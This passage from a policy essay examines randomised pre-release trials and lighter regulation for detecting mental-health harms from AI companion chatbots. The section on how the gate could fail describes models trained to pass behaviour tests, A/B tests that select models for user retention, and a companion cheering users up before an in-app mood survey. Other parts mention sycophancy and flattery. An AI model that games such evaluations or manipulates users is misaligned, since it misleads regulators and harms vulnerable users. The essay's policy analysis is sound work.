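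Reports from the public could reveal some harms that a trial is too small to find. In 2025, Dohnány and colleagues proposed a central reporting platform for users, teachers and therapists. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report side effects of medicines, and argues that regulators could make monitoring for harms mandatory. It also recommends that developers make psychological safety a condition of release.

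*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) argues for combining review before release with liability afterwards, as for medicines, because the threat of lawsuits makes manufacturers keep testing for risks and disclosing them. But liability can also discourage companies from looking for harm, so the law should make the pre-release trial compulsory.

### How the gate could fail

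Companies may train models to pass the test. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that choosing updates by A/B test gradually selects models that keep people coming back, even if nobody intends it. Similarly, if a company trains 20 versions and releases the one that scores best on a behaviour test, that version may only have learned to avoid the phrases that the test penalises. Outsiders could keep part of the test secret, and the trial would still measure the effects on people. But even a mood questionnaire could give misleading results if it appears inside the app, because a companion could cheer users up just before they answer.

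Chat logs can't replace the questionnaire, because some depressed people tell a chatbot everything, while others ask it only for recipes or stop writing. Users who leave can also reverse the result. Suppose 8% of the people who become depressed with product A's feature close their accounts, compared with 3% of those who become depressed without it. The company would then count 9,660 cases with the feature and 9,700 without it, so the feature would look slightly beneficial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking dropout separately in each group. The researchers would also have to contact people who had left, and some wouldn't reply.

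Some effects may take longer to appear than any practical trial could last. If an AI companion slowly replaces a user's friendships, depression might follow only after two or three years. Withholding every feature from the public for that long would be hard to justify on suspicion alone, so the main protection becomes comparing users who have the feature with a group who don't. But people in that group may switch to a competitor's companion, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the harm.

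Consent is another difficulty. In 2014, Facebook published an experiment that had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds without asking for their consent to the experiment, and many people were angry. Companies routinely run A/B tests without asking, but a trial testing whether a feature causes depression should ask for permission, especially if it collects health information. Randomising only those who agree still gives a fair comparison, but the most vulnerable users may refuse, and the result might not apply to them.

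Researchers also can't watch participants deteriorate without intervening. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recommends real-time alerts and a way of guiding people out of a study when the risk becomes too high. These safeguards are necessary, but they make the trial safer than ordinary use, so its results understate the harm. The researchers could partly correct for this by counting each person they withdraw as a possible bad outcome.

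Frequent updates may be the hardest problem. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a year-long trial would end long after the version it tested had been replaced. Adam's Law requires a new assessment when an update "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance, but a small change in tone could affect users' mental health without clearly meeting that definition.

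Small harms can also add up. With 1.34 million people per group, an update that raised depression by 0.02 points would pass the 0.05-point gate slightly more than half the time. Five such updates would together have the same effect as product A, even if each had passed a comparison with the version before it. The company could measure the total by keeping one group on the original version, but it would then have to maintain an old model and fix any dangerous faults in it.

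### Epistemic harm

Nobody knows which test score to use to measure damage to people's judgement. A trial with 500,000 people in each group could reliably detect a change of about 0.006 standard deviations in almost any score, but nobody knows whether a change that small would matter.

Experiments on sycophancy suggest that the same product might pass a gate based on accuracy but fail one based on users' willingness to apologise. A person might also become more accurate with the chatbot but worse at reasoning without it.

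Having a government measure good judgement also carries a political risk. A regulator that tested whether a chatbot had changed users' opinions would have to decide which opinions were mistaken. Testing only questions with verifiable answers would avoid most of this problem, but it would leave out many of the decisions people discuss with chatbots, such as whether to end a marriage.

For now, epistemic harm probably shouldn't have its own pass mark based on user outcomes. A company could still block a model that flatters users too readily, and every few months ask a random sample from both groups to solve problems without a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adding sycophancy to the reporting guidelines for trials of AI treatments. If researchers reported the same measures, they could eventually learn which ones predict lasting harm. For children, Adam's Law similarly requires reasonable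 measures to stop chatbots using excessive praise or flattery, although its definition of harm doesn't mention judgement.

### Lighter options

A full gate is expensive, and many companies and legislatures will prefer something milder. The main alternatives would catch or prevent different harms.

| Option | What it could catch or prevent | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Suicides, psychosis and other striking cases | Extra cases of common illnesses |
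| Independent access to data | Harmful patterns of replies and use | Illness that users never mention |
| Limits for minors | Very heavy use by children | Harm to adults or from moderate use |
| Reversible defaults | Harm from features that users never chose | Harm to users who switch the feature on |

Reporting is the cheapest option, but it depends on someone suspecting the chatbot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the OECD's collection of AI incidents for American chatbot cases that matched its examples of self-harm and harmful chatbot personas. It found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Some of the rise may reflect more harm, but journalists had also started looking for such cases. Under Adam's Law, California must open a public complaints system by 2028, but the extra depression caused by Product A would hardly appear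 in it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* proposes that companies share anonymised records with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would help researchers see which warning signs usually aren't followed by harm. To detect product A's effect, researchers would also need to know who got the feature and when, and to link this to health records or surveys.

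Limits for minors can apply without such evidence. By default, Adam's Law turns off notifications and limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. It also generally stops a companion from using past conversations in new ones, although companies with effective safeguards may allow this for users aged 16 and over. The memory rule may matter more than the time limits, since a companion could cause harm in less than two hours a day. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was common.

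*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans. It favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The concern about cutting children off from useful tools is reasonable. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. But a policy that covers only documented harms will miss diffuse ones unless someone has a duty to look for them.

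For adults, defaults that users can change are easier to defend. A company could leave memory, notifications and a more affectionate personality off until the user turns them on. To measure a feature's effect fairly, the company could randomise the default and still let everyone change it. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other used product A's feature, the difference in depression between the groups would shrink from 0.10 to 0.06 points, and detecting it would take about 880,000 people per group instead of 315,000.
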